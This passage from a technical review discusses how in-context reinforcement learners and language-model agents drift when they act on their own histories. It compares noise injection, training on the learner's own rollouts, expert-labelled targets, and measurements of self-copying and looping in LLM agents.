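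An oracle demonstrator adds another problem, because its actions are evidence of where the goal is. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ in Dark Room, an oracle that wants to go right does so with probability 0.6 and makes each other move with probability 0.1. One step right therefore multiplies the odds that the goal is in that direction by six, relative to a goal that calls for another move. A deployed model that steps right by chance may treat its own step as evidence that the goal is to the right. Rewards in Dark Room are never wrong, so visiting a square and finding no reward rules that square out. With noisy rewards, the same data might produce the latching that Swamy and colleagues found.

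### Mixing noise into continuous actions

Robots choose joint torques or velocities from a continuous range, where a random action need not replace the demonstrator's entirely. Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025), in *Vintix*, blend the two:

$$a = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_D(s) + \varepsilon\,u,$$

where $\pi_D(s)$ is the demonstrator's action and $u$ is a uniformly random action. They used this to build records for 87 control tasks, about 223 million steps in all, and trained one transformer with 300 million parameters and a context of 8,192 steps.

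Blending produces different mistakes from replacement. On a scale from −1 to 1, if the demonstrator chooses 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the executed action lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The records therefore contain many small errors and no large ones until $\varepsilon$ is high. The average executed action is 0.4 instead of 0.5, because the random part pulls it towards the middle of the range. The model trains on executed actions with squared error, so it learns to predict their average and acts more weakly than the demonstrator in noisy stretches. Replacing actions at random shifts the average in the same way, but the demonstrator's choice is still the most common action, so a model that outputs probabilities over a list of actions can pick it.

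Polubarov and colleagues also found that lowering $\varepsilon$ linearly often made performance jump abruptly from random to expert, which could harm training, so they tuned the schedule for some tasks. Performance doesn't always improve steadily as $\varepsilon$ falls. A robot hand, for example, may drop the object at nearly every $\varepsilon$ above some threshold.

Starting with an empty context, the model improved over repeated episodes and came close to its demonstrators' performance on the training tasks. It also nearly matched them when the researchers changed the simulation's gravity or viscosity, though it needed more episodes. It could not yet handle entirely new tasks. It outperformed two earlier general-purpose models that relied on expert data, but those also differed in architecture and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise.

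### Contexts from a random policy

A history of uniformly random actions avoids the problem of the model treating past actions as evidence, but the trainer still needs good targets. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) gets the targets from random behaviour too. For a bandit, they pull arms at random until each has had at least $N$ pulls, and the target is the arm with the highest average reward. For a grid world, they choose a random square, try each possible first move, and continue with random moves for $N$ steps. The target is the first move whose run reaches the goal soonest. If no run reaches the goal within $N$ steps, they choose another square. They call $N$ the trust horizon.

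This works if the move that is best for a random walker is also best for an optimal agent. Chen and Paternain show that this condition holds in their grids, where a single goal gives the only reward, but can fail with two goals, depending on the rewards and the discounting. It could also fail near a cliff. A random walker near the edge often falls, so the method would favor moves away from the edge even if the best path runs along it.

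Labelling can also require a lot of data. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a gap of 0.1 between the two best arms, their theorem requires about 2,900 pulls of every arm in each training task for 95% confidence in the label. This is a worst-case figure, but the context for the same task may be only a few hundred pulls long.

They compared their model with others trained on the same random data, including the value-weighted method of Dong and colleagues, which came second. Random data handicap Algorithm Distillation in particular, as they contain no learning to distil. When the models collected their own context in a bandit, the second-best one had about 3.7 times the regret. In the navigation tasks, the lead was much smaller on self-generated histories than on random ones:

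| Task | Extra return on random histories | Extra return on self-generated histories |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room, 7 × 7 | 149% | 42% |
| Dark Room, 10 × 10 | 267% | 25% |
| Navigation from images | 122% | 22% |

This pattern would appear if unfamiliar histories hurt performance, but it would also appear if the rival method simply gathers more useful data when it is in control. Random contexts also lack long runs on the best arm, which probably limited the uniform-trained transformer of Lin and colleagues.

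### Changing the record or the target

Laskin and colleagues used two further kinds of noise in Algorithm Distillation, neither meant to cure drift. For one, they hid input tokens at random during training "to avoid overfitting to training data". Hiding 30% to 50% of tokens worked best in a version of the key-and-door task, and they used 30% almost everywhere. A model trained this way gets practice with incomplete histories, but the tokens it can still see are unaltered and come from the source algorithm, so it sees no new mistakes.

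Masking might discourage the network from copying its last action, since that action is sometimes missing. In a grid world, though, two successive positions usually reveal the move between them. If the mask hides each token independently with probability 0.3, it hides both the action and at least one of the two positions in only about 15% of cases. The network could still recover its last move in the other 85%.

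For the largest and hardest dark room, a 17 × 17 grid with a single reward, Laskin and colleagues also used label smoothing, which takes a share $\alpha$ of the target's probability and spreads it evenly over all actions. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and five actions, the recorded action gets 0.84 and each other action 0.04, the same probabilities as for executed noise at $p = 0.2$. Smoothing improved in-context learning up to a point, probably because training the model to give every action some probability made it explore more.

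But smoothing leaves the histories clean, so the model never trains on what follows an odd move. If it samples from its predictions, it will also make more odd moves when deployed, which takes it further from its training data. Smoothing may therefore increase the mismatch between training and deployment histories while improving the return.

Corrupting recorded actions has a more serious drawback in a bandit. Suppose a source pulls its favourite arm 90% of the time and each of four others 2.5% of the time, and the trainer then replaces each recorded arm with a random one with probability 0.2. Only about 35% of the entries for a neglected arm now come from pulls of that arm. Most of the rewards recorded for it came from the favourite, so the model learns to give less weight to its evidence about the arms it most needs to check.

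The damage is smaller if the history contains other evidence of what happened. *Gated Memory Policy* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to a robot's past actions but not to the camera images. The policy is a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and turns them into a sequence of future actions by removing noise in steps. At each step, the past actions in its input are also noisy, but one level less than the future actions. The policy sees clean past actions only in the last step, after it has settled the rough shape of the movement.

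Gao and colleagues tested their scheme on a task close to in-context reinforcement learning. A robot pushes a cube of unknown friction towards a target six times, and succeeds if the cube lands on the target in each of the last three pushes. The demonstrator knew the friction but behaved like a learner, starting at a medium speed and then adjusting it up or down. They report that their scheme made the policy more robust than three alternatives did. Without noise, the policy relied too heavily on clean past actions. With a random amount of noise in both training and use, it could lose details it needed. With noise only in training, the clean histories during use no longer matched the training inputs.

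The complete method beat other long-history policies by an average of 30.1% on tasks that need memory. It also includes a switch that turns the history off when it isn't useful, so the noise accounts for only part of that gain.

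## Does training on the learner's own rollouts help?

A trainer can run the partly trained model on new tasks, save the histories it produces, and label each one with a good next action. These histories contain the model's own long, systematic mistakes, which random noise seldom produces. DAgger uses this method for policies that imitate an expert. With an in-context learner, each history includes the model's earlier actions and their rewards, so training on the labels also teaches the model how to respond to a bad start.

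Training on the learner's own rollouts is harder than adding noise because the data change whenever the model changes, and because someone has to supply the right action after a history that no source algorithm would have produced.

### Training in two phases

Wang and colleagues designed a procedure for bandits, pricing and similar problems, where a simulator can compute the best action. It runs for $M$ rounds:

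1. In the first $M_0$ rounds, draw new tasks and let the rule $f$ act in all of them.
2. Save the histories with the best action at each step as the target, and train the model on them.
3. In the remaining rounds, let $f$ act in a share $\kappa$ of the new tasks and the current model in the others. The target is still the best action.
4. Train on each round's histories before drawing the next ones.

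If $M_0 = M$, the model never trains on its own histories, and the procedure is the one Lee and colleagues used.

Wang and colleagues trained for 130 rounds and began mixing after round 50, with $f$ then supplying a third of the histories and the model the rest. A transformer generates a history one action at a time, which takes much longer than running $f$, so they cut the number of histories per round from 96,000 to 960 when mixing began. The model produced 640 of these per round, or about 51,000 over the remaining 80 rounds, compared with a stored pool of one million from $f$.

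Wang and colleagues tested whether the rollouts mattered by training one model that began mixing them into its training data after round 50 and another that never did. After every round, they measured each model's regret on 128 new tasks. They ran the comparison on a pricing problem with six market features, a linear bandit, the newsvendor problem and a 20-armed bandit, using the Decision-Pretrained Transformer for the last. In all four, the mixed model had lower regret in every round after the fiftieth. Each curve seems to come from a single trained model, and the paper plots the gaps without stating their size, but four agreeing comparisons are unlikely to be due to chance.

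More training doesn't explain the difference either. If the unmixed model kept the early settings throughout, it trained on 195,000 batches of histories, while the mixed model trained on only 79,000.

### Histories that give away the answer

The unmixed models may have had an extra disadvantage. Wang and colleagues wanted $f$ to resemble the finished model, so they built it from the best action plus noise that fades over time. In the 20-armed bandit, $f$ never pulls the best arm in the first four pulls, but it does so half the time at pull 16 and 80% of the time at pull 100. When it doesn't pull the best arm, it pulls an arm numbered one or two places away.

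Such pulls are evidence about the best arm. If a history from $f$ begins with arm 7, the best arm must be 5, 6, 8 or 9, whatever the reward was. If the second pull is arm 9, only arm 8 is left. The theory of Wang and colleagues assumes that $f$ uses only the history, and this rule breaks that assumption.

Suppose a model that has learned these regularities perfectly runs on a new task and picks its first arm at random, say arm 7. The chance that the best arm is one of arm 7's four neighbours is only 20%, but the model gives them all of its probability because it treats its own random choice as evidence. If it pulls arm 9 next, it assigns probability 1 to arm 8 being best. If it then pulls arm 8, its three-pull history is outside the training data, because $f$ avoids the best arm at the start and so never produces that history.

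A real network would learn the pattern only roughly, but mixing may help partly by removing this false evidence, because the model's own pulls carry no hidden information about the best arm. This is the latching problem that Swamy and colleagues studied, and on-policy data fix it for the same reason.

Wang and colleagues also tried UCB as $f$, and an even mixture of UCB and their own rule. UCB doesn't have access to the best arm, so its histories are free of this leak. All three versions reached similar regret by the end of training. But all three were trained partly on rollouts, so the test doesn't measure how much rollouts add when the original histories are clean. Lin and colleagues' uniform-trained transformer fell behind Thompson sampling after about 30 pulls, which suggests that rollouts would still help.

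### How many histories should be the model's own?

Wang and colleagues trained the 20-armed bandit model with four values of $\kappa$. Regret was similar for three of them and higher at 0.9:

| Share of histories from $f$ | Most that the model's own histories can be under-represented | Odds favouring a neighbouring arm after one pull | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.6 | similar |
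| 33% | 1.5 times | 3.5 | similar |
| 66% | 2.9 times | 10.7 | similar |
| 90% | 10 times | 46 | worse |

The second column uses the cap for mixtures of complete histories, which is $1/(1-\kappa)$ here. At $\kappa = 1/3$, the training data are close to the histories the model will produce. At $\kappa = 0.9$, a kind of history that the model often produces may be ten times rarer in training.

The third column measures the leak after one pull. It is the probability that the data give to an arm one or two places from the one pulled, divided by the probability they give to a more distant arm, before counting the reward. The correct value is 1, but it rises to 46 at $\kappa = 0.9$ because nearly all the histories come from a rule that pulls close to the best arm.

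Both problems get much worse between 66% and 90%, so the experiment can't separate them. Repeating it with UCB as $f$ would remove the leak and leave only the under-representation. Regret was about as low when the model produced a third of the histories as when it produced more, and higher when it produced only a tenth. The main reason not to use more than a third is the compute needed to generate them.

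### When the data depend on the model

In ordinary supervised learning, the data stay the same while the model changes. Here the model generates part of its own training data, a situation that Perdomo and colleagues named performative prediction in 2020. Formally, Wang and colleagues minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(H_t,\,a^*_t)\,\sim\,\kappa P_f + (1-\kappa)P_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(\mathrm{model}_\theta(H_t),\,a^*_t\big)\right],$$

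where $P_f$ and $P_\theta$ are the distributions of histories when $f$ and the model act. The weights $\theta$ appear twice, once in the prediction and once in the distribution that produces the input. Each round holds the distribution fixed, improves the prediction, and then collects new histories. This can go wrong, because the new weights may produce histories on which the old ones were better.

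Retraining a policy only on its latest rollouts can make it oscillate instead of converging. Suppose a model can output only one number $\theta$, whatever its input, and there are two kinds of history, A and B, with correct answers 0 and 1. Trained with the squared loss, the model outputs the share of B in its data. Suppose also that a model outputting $\theta$ produces B with probability $1-\theta$. If it starts at 0.2, then 80% of its rollouts are B, and retraining on them moves it to 0.8. Now only 20% are B, so retraining moves it back to 0.2, and the cycle repeats.

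A model that can distinguish A from B avoids this, because it outputs 0 for one and 1 for the other regardless of their proportions. Wang and colleagues generalise this in Claim 3.1, arguing that instability doesn't occur when the model class is rich enough. The Bayes-optimal predictor $\mathrm{Alg}^*$ is best whichever policy produced the histories, so every round has the same ideal solution.

Wang and colleagues state in their appendix that the claim assumes unlimited data and a model class that contains the ideal predictor. Training a real transformer meets neither condition, so the claim is a reason to expect stability from a large model but not a guarantee. They also saw no instability in any of their experiments. On a pricing task with eight possible demand curves, they compared histories from models at several stages of training. The histories kept changing, but they moved towards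 those of $\mathrm{Alg}^*$.

Parts of the procedure probably help the model settle. In the example with one number, if a third of the data always comes from $f$, each swing is two thirds the size of the one before, so the swings die out. Keeping all earlier data, as DAgger does, works faster because the 80% and 20% shares average out and the model stops at 0.5. Wang and colleagues also take only 50 small training steps per round in the mixed phase, too few for the model to swing all the way to a new solution.

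Training can converge on a policy that makes bad decisions. If the trainer rolls out the seller that was stuck at a price of 1.5, every history contains only that price, so retraining changes nothing. Training on its own rollouts teaches a model to respond accurately to the histories it produces, but training with these targets doesn't reward it for producing more informative ones.

### What should the target be?

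Best actions are convenient labels because they don't depend on how the history was produced. Developers of models like Algorithm Distillation may prefer to keep the source algorithm as the teacher, but this is possible only with some source algorithms.

UCB can easily supply training targets because its formula works on any history. Suppose the trainer rolls out the network that opened the three-armed bandit with arm 1 twice. UCB's next pull on that history is arm 2, which rules out the position rule just as noisy records do. Training on these targets is DAgger with UCB as the expert. Thompson sampling can also be the expert, and Wang and colleagues list both as possible sources of targets. A model trained this way still can't be expected to do much better than its expert.

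A source algorithm that learns by gradient steps is much harder to query for action labels. With A3C, for example, no existing network has trained on the history that the transformer produced. The trainer could train a new agent on that history, but every labelled history would then need its own training run. The agent would also learn from actions that another policy chose, which can distort the updates of a method like A3C that learns from its own current behaviour.

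A substitute that takes less compute is to save the source's network at many points during its training on the same task. The trainer could find the saved network whose return matches the transformer's current return, and use a slightly later network's action as the label. But two agents with equal returns may have gathered different information about the task. For example, a transformer that has already searched the left half of the room could receive as its label the action of a network that is about to search it.

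Another option is to use the model's own actions as targets and use the rewards to tell good actions from bad. The Online Decision Transformer trains on its own runs this way, with the total reward that followed each action as an extra input. At run time, the user sets that input to a high total. Wang and colleagues tested it on new tasks in a 20-step linear bandit without reward noise. It did no better than choosing actions at random, while their own model learned. The test isn't quite fair, since the method was designed to improve a policy within a single environment, but it does show that training on a model's own rollouts isn't enough when the targets are poor.

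The remaining alternative is to train on reward itself, as reinforcement pretraining does, which requires no labelled actions. It is also the only one of these options that directly rewards exploration, because an early pull that reveals the best arm raises the reward of all later pulls. But it needs far more interaction. Labelled rollouts are attractive because most developers with a simulator can easily get the best action.

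### Student histories and expert targets

Poddar and colleagues built their method, ASTEROID, around a privileged expert. They call the in-context learner the student. In tasks where a hidden fact stays fixed over many episodes, the procedure is:

1. Train a first student on the expert's episodes, with no earlier episodes in the input.
2. In round $k$, draw new tasks and let the current student play $k$ episodes of each. These episodes are the context.
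3. Let the expert play one episode of the same task.
4. Train the student to predict each of the expert's actions, given the context and the expert's steps so far.
5. Add the new data to the old and go to the next round.

The student learns to search from its own failed attempts, as the household robot did in the earlier example.

Poddar and colleagues illustrate this with three doors, one of which gives a reward. The first student has no context and picks a door at random in every episode. In round 1 it plays one episode. If it succeeded, the expert's episode leads to the same door, and if it failed, to one of the other two. The next student therefore learns to repeat a success and avoid the last failure. In round 2, the student plays two episodes, and after two failures on different doors, every expert episode leads to the third. The probabilities of success at deployment are:

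| Student | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First student, no context | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After round 1, reading the last episode | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After round 2, reading the last two | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

The student from round 1 makes a mistake in the third episode by returning to the door it tried first, which has dropped out of its context.

This depends on the *compliance* condition, which requires the policy that produces the contexts to choose its actions from the observed history alone. The student cannot see the hidden fact, so it always complies. If the expert had produced the contexts, they would contain only successes, and "repeat the last door" would fit every record. A student could learn that rule and then return to a wrong door forever. The rule $f$ in Wang and colleagues' experiments also breaks the condition, although two thirds of the mixed-phase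 histories meet it.

Poddar and colleagues lengthen the student's rollouts gradually because a student trained on contexts of $k$ episodes would need a sliding window to play for longer, so it would forget early failures and repeat them. This would fill the data with searches that a finished student wouldn't make. In a robot task, lengthening rollouts gradually was more efficient than sampling their lengths from a fixed range. Their argument that excluding repeated searches reduces the number of possible search orders is weaker when there are many possible goals. With 100 candidate squares and ten episodes, it removes only about 37% of the orders.

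### Why step-by-step advice can fail

Plain DAgger has the expert choose an action at every step of the student's run. ASTEROID instead uses the student's run only as context and takes its targets from an episode that the expert plays itself.

The difference matters when a goal is several steps away. Suppose the reward is equally likely to be ten steps to the left or ten steps to the right, and the student has seen no reward yet. Under DAgger, the expert labels each step of the student's path "left" in half of the tasks and "right" in the other half. The best prediction at each step is 50% left and 50% right, because the student's earlier steps carry no information about the goal. A student that samples from this prediction wanders randomly and takes 100 steps on average to reach either location. In an episode of 20 steps, it reaches one only about 5% of the time.

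The expert walks straight to the goal, so a student trained on the expert's episodes learns to keep going in the direction it has taken. At run time, the student guesses its first step and then copies its own past actions, so it reaches one end in ten steps and finds the reward half the time. This copying is useful here because the student guesses once instead of at every step. ASTEROID keeps this behavior within an episode. Between episodes, the student's contexts come from its own play, so a failure is evidence against the place it searched.

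Poddar and colleagues report that DAgger did worse than plain behaviour cloning in their partially observed tasks, although DAgger usually does better. In the bandit experiments of Swamy and colleagues, each pull gave an immediate result, so there was no sequence of steps to stay committed to.

The fix doesn't teach the student to recover from a wrong guess within an episode. Suppose the student walks to the left end and finds nothing, with ten steps left. The expert never visits the wrong end, so the training data doesn't show what to do next. The student may stand still until the next episode, because the expert stays put once it reaches its goal. This wastes little time when episodes are short and plentiful.

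For tasks that last only one episode, such as finding a peg on a table, Poddar and colleagues use a different version. The student acts for a random part of the episode, then the expert finishes it. The expert's actions are the only training targets. This covers mid-episode failures, and the later targets still teach the student to stick with one guess. The student's part grows from 20–50% of the episode in round 1 to 40–90% in round 3.

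### Results on eleven tasks

Poddar and colleagues tested ASTEROID on grid worlds, mazes, a simulated house and several robots. They compared it with ten other methods, including cloning, DAgger, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and various kinds of reinforcement learning. They used three training runs for most tasks and one for the house. Given the same number of test episodes, ASTEROID earned about twice the return of the other methods.

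In the hardest version of a cube-picking task, the robot could sense only the forces on its fingers and its last action, so it had to work out the positions of both the cube and its own arm. ASTEROID succeeded about 92% of the time and cloning about 48%. Cloning did that well partly because some starting positions needed little searching. In a maze where the agent saw only the 3 × 3 squares around it, ASTEROID succeeded more often than cloning and took about half as long.

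The students also used what they had learned in earlier episodes. In a version of the key-and-door task, one agent found the door first and received nothing, because it didn't have the key. In the following episodes it searched for the key, picked it up, and then went straight to the door.

On a four-legged robot that had to find a hidden goal, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer and RL² had success rates near zero. Random behaviour seldom moves such a robot far, so random contexts contain almost no information about the goal. Poddar and colleagues give this as their main reason for using the student's own contexts. But their expert targets also come from full episodes, whereas the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns from randomly chosen query states, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contexts. The bandit comparison by Wang and colleagues isolates this effect better,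 since its two models had the same architecture and the same kind of target.

Reinforcement learning produced competitive search policies in a 5 × 5 dark room but fell far behind on larger grids and longer tasks. ASTEROID still worked when the trainers added random noise to the expert's actions.

Poddar and colleagues trained student policies in simulation, then tested them on picking up a cube from a small patch of table, using a real robot arm with its cameras off. They report a success rate 40% higher for ASTEROID than for cloning, but each method had only ten trials, so the difference is at most four successes. After a missed grasp, the cloned policy behaved strangely, while ASTEROID's tried other places.

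They also compared the peg-insertion student with Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic that controlled the robot by writing a short program for each sub-task. With only a wrist camera, the language model succeeded about 50% of the time and the student about 78%. With full information, the language model succeeded 65% of the time and the expert 90%. The language model was therefore weaker at handling the peg even when it didn't have to search, so searching explains only part of its deficit. It also had only three demonstrations, while the student had thousands.

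These experiments measure return and success, as most of the earlier ones do. Neither group computed the loss at each step on both the source's histories and the model's own, so their results can't show whether training on rollouts stopped errors from growing during a run or lowered the error rate from the start.

### Self-collected histories without rewards

An earlier experiment came closer to that test. In *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Online Self-Supervision*, Pong, Nair and colleagues (2022) studied agents trained on stored data, including rewards, from many tasks. An encoder network turns a set of recorded steps into a short vector describing the task, and a policy reads that vector along with the current state. On a new task, the agent explores, encodes the data it collects, and acts on the result. Its weights stay fixed during the new task, and it has to adapt from data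 it collected itself. It isn't a sequence model, though, because its encoder ignores the order of the steps.

Pong and colleagues tested one trained policy for a four-legged robot that had to run in an unknown direction, giving it vectors computed either from stored data or from the policy's own exploration. The policy improved as training went on when the vectors came from stored data, but performance dropped when they came from its own exploration. The policy was the same in both cases, so the source of the history must have made the difference.

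Pong and colleagues found that the agent's own histories moved the encoder's vector distribution much further from its starting point than stored histories did, so the policy received vectors unlike those it had trained on. This suggests that the agent's exploration was not simply less informative than the stored data, since an uninformative history should leave the distribution close to where it started. Pong and colleagues give the example of a robot whose stored data came from a person guiding it smoothly. The robot's own exploration may be jittery, which does not harm the search but changes the history that the encoder receives.

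Their remedy was to let the agent collect more histories in the environment without anyone scoring them. It works in two phases:

1. Train the encoder, the policy and a value estimate on the stored data. Also train a reward decoder, a network that predicts the reward for a step from the task vector.
2. Let the agent explore with randomly drawn task vectors. Use the decoder to fill in the missing rewards, and continue training the policy and the value estimate on the enlarged data.

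In the second phase, Pong and colleagues freeze the encoder and decoder because there are no true rewards to correct them. The policy therefore adapts to the vectors its own exploration produces, but the encoder's response to unusual histories does not change.

They report much better adaptation on simulated walking and manipulation tasks, with results comparable to those of agents that had true rewards for all of their interaction. If exploration takes the agent to states that the stored data don't cover, the decoder's synthetic rewards may be wrong, and the policy still learns from them. A privileged expert doesn't have this problem as long as it can act well from any state.

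### What the rollouts cost

The methods differ in what they require besides computing time:

| Method | Runs of the learner during training | What the trainer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | about 51,000 histories of up to 100 steps | a simulator and the best action at each step |
| Poddar and colleagues, peg insertion | about 16,000 episodes, shared with the expert | a simulator and a privileged expert |
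| Reinforcement learning, same task | about 100 million steps | a simulator and rewards |
| Pong and colleagues | extra exploration without rewards | stored data with rewards, and an environment that is safe to explore |

Poddar and colleagues say that ASTEROID needed up to 100 times less interaction than reinforcement learning, but by their own figures the ratio is about 25 if training episodes last 240 steps, as the test episodes do. ASTEROID's 16,000 episodes would then come to about 4 million steps, compared with 100 million for reinforcement learning. The ratio could be larger at equal success rates, because a reinforcement learner with a wrist camera reached only about 10% success on the peg task after four days.

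The expert adds to the compute required. For the peg task, Poddar and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with access to the simulation's full state, which took about 8 hours to pass 90% success. Training the student took another few hours, mostly spent on rollouts. In grid worlds, the expert is a shortest-path planner that takes almost no compute, but the student needs many rollouts. If it plays $k$ episodes per task in round $k$, with 1,000 tasks per round, it plays 55,000 episodes in ten rounds, while the expert plays 10,000.

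When a hidden fact stays fixed over many episodes, the expert can work in advance, because the trainer only needs stored expert episodes from the same tasks the student plays. DAgger needs an expert who can answer at every state the student reaches, which is harder when the expert is a person.

Even when expert labels are easy to get, the expert limits what the student can learn. Suppose a sign in a side corridor shows which of 100 doors has the reward. The expert already knows the right door, so it never visits the sign, and a student that imitates it learns to try one door after another. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that the student can't gather information that lies outside the expert's behaviour. They suggest training a small correction on top of the student. Reward would be the natural training signal, because finding the sign helps in every later episode. Their student may also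 explore unsafely, since its guesses can take it to places the expert would avoid on that task. In a simulator, this only wastes a run, but on a real machine the early student's mistakes can cause damage.

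## Do language-model agents drift in the same way?

A language-model agent works through a task by writing tool calls, such as a search or an edit to a file, and reading what the tools return. Developers often train one by supervised fine-tuning on transcripts from a stronger model, the teacher, which is behaviour cloning. The student reads the teacher's calls during training, but when it runs by itself it reads its own calls, the errors they caused and any summaries it wrote to save space.

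A language-model agent's transcript grows like a bandit history, one action and its result at a time. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), almost every agent framework copies each action into the transcript word for word, even when the action failed.

The parallel is imperfect in some respects. Before fine-tuning, a language model is trained on a vast amount of text, including examples of people making mistakes and correcting them, so a messy transcript is less unfamiliar to it than a history that opens with two pulls of arm 1 is to a transformer trained on UCB records. Its feedback is also richer, because an error message can name the missing file, while a bandit returns only a number. Many developers also train agents by reinforcement learning on the agents' own attempts, so those models have already been trained on self-generated transcripts. But few of these models were trained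 on records of a learner improving, which is how an Algorithm Distillation model learns to follow poor play with better play.

### Drift or length?

Language models get worse as their context grows, regardless of who wrote the text in it, an effect known as context rot. Agent transcripts are long. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 154 turns and 8 million tokens per problem on a set of software tasks. That total presumably counts the transcript again at every turn, so the average is about 52,000 tokens per turn. A success rate that falls over such a run is therefore weak evidence of drift. A better test is to keep the context length about the same and change what the model wrote.

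*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment close to the two-loss test described earlier. Nine models played a controller, reading either their own earlier replies or the real controller's. Averaged over all prompts, the real history raised the overlap with the correct reply by only 0.010, which could easily be chance. Under one over-specified prompt, the score on self-generated history fell within the first ten turns and never recovered, while the score on the real history stayed flat for all 36 turns. Each bare "Roger" in the context made another more likely. One model answered "Roger" three times in a row and then missed a handoff that it handled correctly when given the real history.

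Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, controlled for context length. They gave five models 627 tasks, either as one complete instruction or in pieces over several turns. Every model scored lower with the pieces. On a scale from 0 to 1, the drop was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then replayed the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." This raised the average score by 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss. On a subset of 264 conversations, they also repeated the filler until it was as long as the original reply. The gain was 0.068 with the long filler and 0.069 with the short one, so shortening the context doesn't explain the gain.

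The average combines large effects in both directions. Removing the replies helped models choose function calls (+0.223) but hurt their code writing (−0.133), perhaps because the replies contained code that models could build on. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse without its replies. When the researchers replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong, 31.5% of the replacements helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% hurt. If errors compounded strongly, replacing an early reply should help much more than replacing a late one, but the position of the reply made little difference.

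Other measurements show larger losses but don't separate the effect of the model's own mistakes from that of a longer history. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), three models, including Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, answered about 60% of questions correctly in turns 1 to 5 but only about 10% after turn 20. In dialogues whose questions never got harder, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14%, compared with 82% to 86% when the models read a verified summary instead. The summary was both shorter than the transcript and free of the model's mistakes.

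Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, kept transcripts well within the models' capacity and compared ways of cutting them. Average scores on eight agent tasks were:

| Model | Whole history | Last six rounds | Cut back to one round whenever it reaches twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
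| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

Cutting the history removes both length and self-imitation, so the scores can't separate their effects. The researchers also measured attention, which is how much each output word draws on each input word. As the transcript grew, the models attended more to their own replies and about as much as before to the user's messages. When writing the tenth word of a new reply, for example, they attended unusually strongly to words near the tenth position of earlier replies. This pattern fits copying better than general overload.

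### Rewards in the prompt

A frozen language model can also face a task much like a bandit learner's. In direct in-context reinforcement learning, the prompt contains the model's raw past attempts at a task, each with its reward, and the model tries again. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested whether such a model follows the rewards or copies its past attempts.

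In a first test, Qwen-3.5-9B built up its own record across 50 attempts on programming problems and 10 on ScienceWorld, a text game about school science. In different runs, the record showed the true rewards, flipped rewards (the worst attempt got the best score), random rewards or none. The model did better with a record than without one in all four cases, and the performance curves were close together. Flipped rewards lowered performance slightly on the programming tasks.

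They then gave six models the same five attempts under each kind of reward. Of the 360 combinations of model and problem, 147 improved with true rewards, but true rewards beat both flipped and random ones in only 14. This count probably understates the effect of rewards, because it leaves out cases where true rewards tied for the best score. Such ties must have been common, since true rewards would come out on top about a third of the time if rewards had no effect and scores never tied.

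The test of copying is more direct. Kwon and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten earlier programs and measured how often a new program had the same structure as one of them:

| What the model read | New programs matching an earlier one |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 16.3% |
| Ten attempts without rewards | 34.3% |
| Ten attempts with true rewards | 30.5% |
| Ten attempts, all labelled as failures | about 27% |
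| Ten attempts with true rewards and an instruction to try something different | about 30% |
| A written summary of what went wrong | about 12% |

The model responded to rewards by repeating the best attempt slightly more often and the worst slightly less, but the order of the attempts mattered more. Moving the best attempt to the end of the record raised the rate at which the model repeated it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

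The content of the attempts also mattered less than expected. On programming problems, attempts with shuffled lines, or with an inserted token that broke the program, helped as much as intact ones, whereas attempts at a different problem roughly halved the score. Kwon and colleagues also compared records the model had built up over a full run with sets of independent first tries. If the model had been learning from its rewards, the built-up records should have been more useful, but they were about as useful on programming and worse on ScienceWorld, with an average score of −42.2 against −32.5 for the independent tries.

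A model that copies this way resembles the expert-trained transformer of Laskin and colleagues, which kept performing at whatever level its context showed. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations, in which a model's final answer resembled its previous reply equally closely whether the conversation had been good or bad. However, the models in Kwon and colleagues' experiments performed no worse when they copied from a record than when they had none. Those experiments used open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters and mid-range commercial models, so the results may not hold for the largest models or for models trained to learn from rewards in context.

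### Loops and self-written summaries

On a long task, an agent's transcript may outgrow the model's context window. The usual solution is to have the model summarise the older part and continue from the summary. Mistakes can then enter the history through the model's actions or through its descriptions of them.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, studied loops, a visible failure in which an agent repeats an earlier call and gets the same result. On CodeGym, a collection of tasks that need many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history. The share rose to 57.3% when the agent summarised its history at 4,096 tokens and to 64.7% at 2,048. Runs with loops failed more often than runs without them, at 85% against 68% for Qwen3-8B and 48% against 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

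Part of this is forgetting. The researchers copied 300 summarised histories and removed the record of the latest completed call from each copy. Qwen3-8B repeated that call in 48.8% of samples without the record and in 3.3% with it. But in a quarter of the summarised runs, the agent repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its context, and summaries that listed every past call hardly reduced the loops. The record of a failed call can itself do harm, as the small agents in *Feedback That Backfires* tended to repeat a call they had just seen fail.

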